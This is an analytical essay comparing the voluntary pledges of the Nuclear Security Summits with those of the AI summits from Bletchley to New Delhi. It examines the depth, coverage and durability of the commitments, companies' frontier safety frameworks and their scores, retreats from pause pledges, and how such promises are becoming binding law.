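Britain described its arrangements more briefly, saying that it based its accounting for military material on "UK legislation and industry best practice". Pakistan said that it had secured "all" its nuclear materials but gave no supporting details. The other nuclear-armed states at the summit said nothing on the subject, according to Ratz and Roth, and Russia was absent. The leaders made no joint commitment to keep working on military materials. Pomper (2016), in *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger*, called the neglect of military and radiological materials "a serious omission", especially because there would be no further summit to correct it.

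Some bilateral work continued. American and British officials met in August 2016 to discuss the physical security of nuclear weapons. The United States and China had begun a dialogue on nuclear security that February, and Ratz and Roth urged them to add military materials to it.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues also suggested that states use a future review conference of the CPPNM to extend its provisions beyond civilian material. The parties left Article 2(5) unchanged at the 2022 conference.

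## How the form of an agreement limits what it can achieve

The parties broke no promise when they left Article 2(5) unchanged in 2022, because none of them had promised to extend the treaty to military materials. Many complaints about the summits are likewise about things participants never promised to do. An agreement can disappoint because participants break their promises, which is poor compliance, or because they keep them all and still achieve little. An agreement's ceiling is the most it could achieve, given its form and scope, if every participant kept every promise.

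Poor compliance and limited commitments need different remedies. Reminders, money, technical help or penalties may improve compliance, but they cannot increase what an agreement would achieve with full compliance. To do that, governments have to promise more or include what they left out.

States generally complied well with their summit pledges. Davenport counts more than 935 national commitments over the six years, with at least eight from every country. States had completed over 80 per cent of the 2010 pledges by the second summit. By early 2018 they had completed or made progress on nearly all the pledges from all the summits, and a check against public sources suggested that they had reported honestly. Counting progress as well as completion is a generous test, and Davenport concedes that nobody can say exactly what share of the pledges states fulfilled. Still, unfulfilled pledges explain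 little of what the summits did not achieve.

The most an agreement can achieve depends on how much its promises require (depth), how much of the problem they apply to (coverage) and how long their effects last (durability).

### Depth

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that good compliance can be a misleading sign of success. They were answering the "managerial" school, scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. These scholars blamed most violations on ambiguous texts, weak administrations and social or economic change, and concluded that technical help, openness and better dispute settlement would do more good than penalties.

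Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to show that cutting music budgets does no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

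Judging treaties fairly requires a measure of how much they demand. Downs and colleagues propose measuring the "depth of cooperation", or how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation when the agreement was signed or from the trend before then.

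A simple model connects the depth of an agreement with its enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods and consider a mutual cut. Both would gain from it, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff while the other cut. As the proposed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only penalty is suspending the agreement. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the threat of a two-period suspension can sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. The general result is that deeper agreements need heavier penalties, so states unwilling to punish each other will tend to settle for shallow ones.

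The historical evidence is suggestive. SALT II, a 1979 arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let their total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The START treaty of 1991 fits the theory less well, because it cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues partly discount it because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That is reasonable here, but a theory is hard to test when its best counterexamples can be set aside this way.

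The summits fit the theory fairly well. Davenport writes that the emphasis on reporting back encouraged commitments that were "achievable rather than aspirational". She intends this as praise, but it also means that states chose easier commitments. Malin and Roth complained that the summits had often picked "low-hanging fruit". Participants could not agree even in principle to stop the build-up of separated plutonium, and the civilian stock has grown by about 55 tonnes since 2014.

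*The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) reports that the summits led to the removal of more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from civilian use. That is enough for roughly sixty bombs, but less than 0.1 per cent of the world's stock. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What the data shows*, Russia alone has produced 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material since 2023, more than twice the amount removed.

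A few pledges did ask for real change. In 2016, China and India joined the 2014 pledge on IAEA recommendations and peer review, although they had not previously been open to initiatives like it. Davenport also credits the summits with changing the reputation of IPPAS missions. Governments had seen the missions as a service for countries with poor security, but came to see them as normal practice for responsible countries.

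The tariff model also fits nuclear security imperfectly. A country that secretly keeps its tariffs gains at its partner's expense, whereas a government that neglects its guards saves some money but gains no advantage over anyone and may be the first victim of a theft. The greater obstacle is probably complacency. Malin and Roth found that workers, managers and even national leaders in many places still dismissed the threat as remote. Persuasion and technical help can reduce complacency, so the lack of penalties probably weakened the summits less than it would have weakened a trade agreement.

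### Why governments choose soft law

Lawyers call an agreement "hard" when its obligations are legally binding and precise and a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. An agreement becomes softer as any of these properties weakens. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that governments often have good reasons to prefer softer agreements. These are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, help states with different interests compromise, and let states act before they know exactly what a problem will require.

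Most of these reasons apply to nuclear security. Governments want to keep guard arrangements secret, and a country with a single research reactor has little in common with one that has hundreds of tonnes of HEU. The argument from uncertainty, that voluntary guidance should be easy to revise as threats change, is less convincing because the IAEA has not updated INFCIRC/225 for 15 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds growing gaps in the document's recommendations on insiders, computer security and new technologies. The agency began a revision in 2024.

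Stricter forms of agreement make a promise more believable. Guzman (2003) points out that a formal treaty, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring all increase the consequences of breaking an agreement. But a government deciding whether to join will consider the same consequences, and may stay out or insist on weaker terms. A host who demands a treaty can therefore end up with promises as general as those in the CPPNM amendment.

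### Coverage

If a share *s* of the total risk comes from material not covered by an agreement, the participants can remove at most a share 1 − *s* of the total, even if they eliminate all the risk from the material it covers. For example, if a quarter of the risk comes from material not covered, they can remove at most three-quarters.

At the end of 2014, 83 per cent of weapons-usable material by weight was outside civilian programmes. But *s* is a share of risk, and risk does not rise in proportion to weight. Thieves need only enough material for one bomb, and a store with ten tonnes does not offer them ten times the opportunity of a store with one. The 17 per cent in civilian programmes is therefore not an upper limit on the share of risk that the summits could have removed.

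Military sites' share of the material can differ widely from their share of the risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Twenty military sites hold 83 tonnes of material and thirty civilian sites hold 17. Over 10,000 years, thieves steal a bomb's worth on average once from each military site and four times from each civilian site, which makes 20 military thefts and 120 civilian ones. Military material is mostly HEU, which is easier to use, so the example assumes that thieves build a bomb after 30 per cent of the military thefts and 10 per cent of the civilian ones. They therefore build 6 bombs from military material and 12 from civilian material. The military sites hold 83 per cent of the tonnage but account for a third of the risk.

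The result depends heavily on how well each kind of site is guarded. The table varies only the number of thefts.

| Thefts per military site | Thefts per civilian site | Bombs from military material | Bombs from civilian material | Share of risk outside a civilian agreement (*s*) | Most that it could remove (1 − *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 12 | 67% | 33% |
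| 8 | 2 | 48 | 6 | 89% | 11% |

The public record does not show which row is closest to reality. The answer may depend more on staff than on physical barriers or the amount of material. Insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026). Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require employees at these facilities to report suspicious activities.

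The formula also treats the two groups of sites as independent, which they may not be. If civilian sites became much harder to steal from, some thieves would turn to military ones, and the agreement would achieve less than 1 − *s*. It could achieve more if governments applied civilian rules to their military stocks, as Britain says it does with the IAEA's recommendations.

Coverage also depends on who takes part. Matchett reports that the summit countries, by their own estimate, controlled almost 98 per cent of the world's nuclear material. That share fell when Russia stayed away in 2016. Russia and the United States together hold 79 per cent of weapons-usable material, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026).

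### Durability

These limits compound. In the first row of the table, an agreement on civilian material could remove two-thirds of the total risk. If its promises were only strong enough to halve the civilian risk, it could remove one-third. If half of that improvement disappeared once leaders stopped meeting, the lasting reduction would be one-sixth of the total risk.

Some improvements last without further effort. Once a plant has diluted highly enriched uranium to low-enriched uranium, nobody has to guard that uranium as bomb material again. Guards, training and inspections, by contrast, need money every year, and officials have to keep asking for it.

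The leaders tried to hand their work over to existing institutions in 2016, with mixed results. Davenport finds that Interpol took significant steps against smuggling, but that the UN's action plan led to relatively little. Other priorities, limited funds and resentment of the summits sometimes held up progress at the IAEA. The United States tried to continue the custom of bringing new pledges to the agency's nuclear security conferences, but few governments followed. The Global Initiative, which had grown to 89 countries, paused its work after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its successor has 63 members, not including Russia, China or India.

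Inviting only some countries also did lasting damage. Eleven gift baskets became IAEA circulars that any member could join, but by mid-2021 ten of them had each gained only one to three new states, and most of those states had attended the summits. Rafael Grossi, then a senior IAEA official, said in 2016 that countries left out of the summits objected to "instructions from a club of 53 nations". Diplomats in Vienna learned to avoid mentioning the summits.

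The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) Nuclear Security Index gives a rough picture of what happened next. NTI has used it since 2012 to score countries out of 100 on their laws, regulations, stocks and international commitments. Holgate (2020) reported in *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* that progress had slowed significantly after substantial improvements between 2012 and 2018. In 2023, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points, according to NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*.

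In the 2026 edition, ten of the 22 countries with such material improved their scores, eight declined and four stayed the same. Of the two largest holders, Russia lost seven points and the United States lost ten, the largest drop any country has had between editions. The organisation names twelve countries that now drive progress, including Ghana, Jordan and Finland, so in some places improvement did not depend on leaders' meetings.

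The timing of the decline is consistent with the view that the summits had sustained progress, but there are other explanations. Russia suspended cooperation and produced more material. In the United States, the main cause was that the nuclear regulator lost some of its independence, partly through executive orders issued in 2025. Both countries are parties to the amended CPPNM, so a legal duty did not prevent the decline either.

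The scores need some caution because they reflect written rules better than guards' actual conduct, and the organisation revises its method for each edition. A country's rank can also depend on factors other than the quality of its security. Security Magazine reported that the United States came thirteenth in the first edition and would have come second but for its large number of nuclear sites.

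### What would have happened without the summits

Besides the material removed, the summits left behind new training centres, stronger national laws and more peer reviews. Malin and Roth cite a White House count of twenty states that had hosted or invited reviewers by 2016. The number of countries that gave up their material is the best-documented result, although sources disagree about it:

- The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI nuclear materials security index* counted 32 states with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012. The number was down to 22 in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2023 NTI Index EI Methodology* (2023) and has not changed since.
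- Malin and Roth called Argentina the 18th state to clear out its material since the summit process began.
- Davenport lists 14 countries that gave up their HEU between December 2010 and August 2017, with Argentina as the 11th.

Malin and Roth may have started counting earlier. Davenport also includes Switzerland, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative still counts as a holder. Both could be right if Switzerland has no HEU but still has some plutonium.

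Countries had been giving up this material long before 2010. More than fifty held at least a kilogram in the early 1990s, and the number fell by about one a year over the next two decades. Davenport's list averages about two a year. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ, but it suggests that clearances became more frequent during the summit years. The dates also suggest that the summits served as deadlines. Mexico and Ukraine finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina finished in April 2016, the month the last summit closed. Davenport's list has no entry after August 2017.

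However, five of the 14 countries never attended a summit: Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan. They might have removed their material anyway, though Obama's wider campaign may have helped. Many projects in the participating countries were nearly ready when the summits began, so governments would probably have removed most of this material eventually, though some of it years later. Removing it early was still an achievement.

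The slowdown after 2017 does not show that another summit would have produced more removals. The easier removals had been completed by then, and Malin and Roth had warned that political obstacles would make further progress difficult, especially on the hundreds of kilograms of HEU in Belarus and South Africa.

### The case for the voluntary form

Limits on what an agreement can achieve are a poor reason to reject it if the alternative is no agreement. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow treaties, as long as nobody takes them as proof that deeper ones would work without enforcement.

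Voluntary pledges also let willing governments go ahead without the others. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that many participants thought the most substantive commitments were in the gift baskets rather than the communiqués. Matchett concludes that the hosts had little reason to keep the meetings small, since an unwilling state could not block a gift basket. Holgate, who had worked on the summits for the American government, told her that only about ten more states would have come if invitations had been open to all.

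Davenport wants to use the same model for nuclear disarmament. In her 2024 proposal for the Arms Control Association, she argues that the existing disarmament forums rely too heavily on consensus. Russia alone blocked the final document of the 2022 NPT review conference, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. Among other things, a government at one of her summits could:

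- declare how much fissile material its military holds;
- publish its number of warheads;
- promise not to increase that number;
- recommit to the moratorium on nuclear tests.

The first of these would bring military materials into a voluntary process, so the form of the security summits did not make the exclusion of those materials inevitable. Davenport also tries to correct some of the summits' weaknesses. For example, she recommends a common reporting form because states' reports to the security summits varied widely in detail.

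The summit model may work less well for disarmament. Davenport attributes much of the security summits' success to a goal that nobody opposed, keeping bombs away from terrorists. Nuclear-armed states agree on disarmament only in principle, and each would worry about losing an advantage if it froze its arsenal while a rival did not. Disarmament is much closer to the tariff model than guarding a reactor is, so voluntary pledges would probably be shallow. They could still be worth having, since the current forums produce so little.

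Soft commitments can also harden over time. Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members imposed authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, where a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it. However, the GATT was already a treaty, so its members were strengthening a legal duty they had already accepted.

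The summits helped bring the CPPNM amendment into force, but governments had drafted it years earlier. The summits' own central pledge on IAEA recommendations and peer review is still voluntary. Governments can build on that pledge when INFCIRC/225 is revised and at the treaty's next review conference, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative expects in 2027.

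## Voluntary commitments at the AI summits

Governments have held four AI summits: Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Like the nuclear summits, they produced political commitments rather than treaties. But companies made the most detailed promises, and a government can bind a company by law without its consent.

### What the governments agreed

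The table compares the main texts on legal force, precision and outside checks.

| Text | Who made the promises | Binding | Specific | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | No | No | None |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | No | No | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | No | Slightly: an aim to propose risk thresholds before the next summit | None |
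| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | No | Partly: each company to publish a framework by a set date | None required |
| Paris statement (2025) | Countries and the EU | No | No | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | No | No | None |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Each country would write its own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A signatory could hardly have broken these promises without refusing to cooperate at all.

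In the summit's declaration, governments said only that developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Some accounts made the result sound stronger. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, described a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading companies "subjecting advanced AI models to a battery of safety tests before release". He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that had argued for such a commitment.

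Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the promised access.

The governments came closest to a specific promise at Seoul. In the ministerial statement, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. In a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk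 thresholds". The ministerial statement was weaker than that, because a government could keep to it without agreeing on any threshold.

The agenda then widened at the Paris summit. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. EU officials had classed the summit's statement as a "non-binding instrument" before it was adopted.

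By the New Delhi summit, severe risks had almost disappeared from the governments' declaration. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times. Participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives on topics such as access to computing, skills and energy efficiency. On safety, they recognise the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also describes a shift in focus from existential risk at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi.

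China, Russia, the United States and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi text, so participation was much wider than at Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China had signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. The text became weaker, perhaps partly because more countries had to accept it, but India had also chosen a theme that appealed to developing countries.

The companies' promises changed as well. Their two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments concern data on how people use AI in the economy and the testing of models in different languages and cultures, according to *The Big Picture*, a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group. Neither deals with catastrophic risk. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

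### The companies' promises at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are the summits' most substantial text. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. In their declaration, the leaders at Seoul only "note" these commitments and do not adopt them as their own.

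Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy for judging how dangerous its models are and deciding how to respond. The table follows the eight clauses of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

| Clause | What a company promises | What it decides for itself |
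|---|---|---|
| I | To assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether to assess during training and whether to use outside evaluators |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain them, and monitor whether a model has crossed them | Where to set the thresholds and how far to consult its home government |
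| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will secure unreleased models | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | Whether its safeguards are good enough |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to carry out clauses I to IV | How much to invest |
| VI | To assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient |
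| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out clauses I to VI | What to withhold as dangerous or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | To explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in assessing its risks, its framework and its compliance | Whether to involve them |

Parts of these commitments are firmer than anything in the nuclear communiqués. In 2010, states with HEU reactors promised only to "consider, where appropriate" converting the reactors. Under clause IV, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. It was also easy to check whether companies met the deadline for publishing a framework.

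Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so it can set the thresholds so high that it never has to stop. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not give anyone outside the company that job. A company that involves no outsiders can satisfy clause VIII by disclosing that fact, so the clause requires less than even the 2014 nuclear pledge to host reviews "periodically".

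The definition of "frontier AI" covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose models lag behind could claim that most of the clauses do not yet apply to it. The signatories also said that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly.

If all twenty companies had kept every promise, each would have published a framework with thresholds it had chosen itself and stopped work on any model it judged too dangerous. That would be worthwhile, but the public would have to trust the companies' judgement.

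### How many companies published a framework

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories and finds that eight, including all three from China, had not kept their promise to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which were among the first sixteen signatories but are missing from that paper's lists of companies with and without frameworks.

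Some companies still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, advised Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, and the drafters of the pledge used them as a model. So at most nine of the twelve companies can have written a framework because of the pledge. The British government told Parliament that it had also encouraged companies to publish safety policies before Bletchley.

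The deadline seems to have helped, as the dates of the nuclear summits did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed eleven published policies soon after the Paris summit, although xAI's was still a draft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the twelve policies in 2025. But new laws were also approaching, and some companies may have been preparing for those.

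### What the frameworks say

The published frameworks may not all fulfil the pledge. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, examined the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline and found that most, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met it, according to its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). The test was strict, since a company failed by missing a single component.

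Stelling and colleagues, who work with SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks in more detail. They scored each framework on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from zero, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers scored each framework first, and two others reviewed the scores.

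| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% each |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median was 18 per cent. Low marks are partly what one would expect, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a benchmark that no AI company was likely to meet. The other industries have had decades to develop their practices. A fairer comparison is with what companies already do: one that copied the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent. So most companies could triple their score without inventing anything. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.)

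The detailed findings match the weaknesses in the Seoul text. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders often could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

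A company can also fail to keep the commitments in its framework. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the framework's draft, and Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations.

### Whether companies did what they promised

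The best evidence on how companies have acted comes from an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They covered matters such as adversarial testing, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-generated content. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed almost the same eight as "current best practices", so a study of the White House commitments is also indirect evidence about the Seoul commitments.

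Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

The average was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numerical values a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 per cent there, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

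These figures probably understate what companies did. Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Companies have good reason to say little about how they protect their weights, just as nuclear operators keep guard arrangements secret. Some of the sixteen also had few weights of their own to protect, because they mainly use other developers' models.

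The scores may overstate the pledges' effect, because a company earned a point for anything it did, even if it would have done the same without promising. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and they want companies to report after six months on what they have changed. The White House created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so a company that kept all of them had no regular way to prove it.

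Wang and colleagues looked for any evidence that a company had done something, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how well its written policy compared with those of mature industries. The average of 53 per cent therefore does not mean that companies behave better than their frameworks suggest.

### Withdrawing a promise

A company can leave a voluntary pledge more easily than a state can leave a treaty. A party to the CPPNM has to give 180 days' notice to leave, but Anthropic only had to publish a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

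In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

It is unclear whether this is consistent with the commitments Anthropic signed at Seoul. Clause IV contains no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. But the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they gave public reasons, so Anthropic could say it had followed the agreed procedure.

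Other companies had included similar exceptions earlier. On the opening day of the Paris summit, the creator of an online tracker of the Seoul pledges complained about these exceptions in *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*. He asked whether he had missed a passage in the pledges that let companies abandon them "if others are doing worse".

The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Several of the experts have long been worried about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the panel was not a neutral sample of opinion. Mistral also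 objected that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt. These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks.

There is a serious argument for dropping such a pledge. If the most careful company stops while others continue, less careful developers may build equally dangerous models. The careful company would also lose customers and influence. AI development fits the tariff model much better than nuclear security does, because a company that keeps working may gain a great deal when a rival pauses.

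The same argument implies that companies might accept a pause if everyone had to stop together. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. By the Future of Life Institute's account of these statements, companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to agree to stop at the same time on terms others could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when to end it.

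### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

The AI companies' nearest equivalent to peer review is a promise from September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

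An evaluator working inside a company could learn more than a short, pre-arranged IPPAS mission, because they could follow a model through training and would be harder to impress with a well-prepared example. The value of the arrangement will depend on details such as who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whom they may tell. If their findings stay as secret as an IPPAS report, a company could ignore them without outsiders noticing. A company that has promised access voluntarily can also end it later.

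On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor would still be an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which involved no monitoring. The value of the audits depends largely on whether the auditors publish enough for others to tell if a company has passed.

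### What aviation and nuclear power suggest

Voluntary schemes have worked in other dangerous industries. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) find that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. They draw four lessons from each industry, using evidence that includes regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories.

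They argue that companies have expertise and resources that can help deal with new risks, and that an industry group can use these without overburdening its members. They make five recommendations to such groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The Forum's six members scored highest on the White House commitments, each with at least 60 per cent. But membership may not be the cause, because the six are also among the largest developers, were all in the first group to sign, and can afford to publish a lot about their work.

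The precedent is limited, partly because INPO is backed by a regulator that can close plants. Like nuclear operators, AI companies have some interest in each other's safety, but they compete intensely to release the most capable model. Simpson and colleagues address two further recommendations to national regulators, so they do not present industry initiatives as a replacement for government. Their cases support voluntary schemes backed by law more strongly than voluntary schemes alone.

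### From promises to law

The EU's AI Act now provides some of that law. It imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. According to The Next Web, the EU has also been able to inspect models since August 2026.

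California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Illinois has since passed a law on audits of frontier developers, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

Relying on voluntary commitments therefore limits what the AI summits can achieve by themselves, but governments have still gone further. Binding law also existed alongside the nuclear summits, but the states it applied to would accept only general duties. AI companies, by contrast, can lobby against a California or EU law but cannot veto it.

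The summit pledges' influence on these laws is harder to establish. Lawmakers borrowed the safety framework, the central promise of the Seoul text, but companies had invented it before Seoul, and the EU had largely settled its Act by then. The Seoul pledge's most likely effect was to spread the practice. By the time California passed its law, twelve companies had frameworks or were about to publish one, so legislators were asking for something the industry had already accepted. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) count the Seoul commitments among the series' main early achievements and want a more formal structure to replace its improvised succession of hosts.

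Making a framework legally binding does not make it clearer. Stelling and colleagues note that it is uncertain what would violate SB-53. If a company has written that it "may consider" a pause, a court can hardly fine it for deciding against one. The law may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since precise promises are easier to break. The draft nuclear security convention of 2015 had a similar weakness. The EU's approach is stronger in this respect because the Code, not the company, sets the criteria.

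These laws also leave gaps, since a developer that does not do business in Europe or the American states concerned may never have to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by late 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign at Seoul.

Governments can also act against a company without any safety framework. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export-control powers and cited national security.

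## Military and national-security exclusions in AI agreements

Governments that cite national security to control AI companies also cite it to keep their own military and intelligence work out of AI agreements. They can do this with an exclusion clause, like Article 2(5) of the amended CPPNM. They can also write about AI in general without mentioning military use, so that nobody promises anything specific about it. Or they can discuss military AI in a separate forum with different members and promises.

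| Agreement | How it leaves out military AI |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Silence |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement (2024) | Silence |
| Paris statement (2025) | Silence, with a separate declaration on weapons for willing states |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Silence |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Clause on military, defence and national-security uses |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Clause on defence, and an opt-out for national security |
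| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Clause on the military domain |

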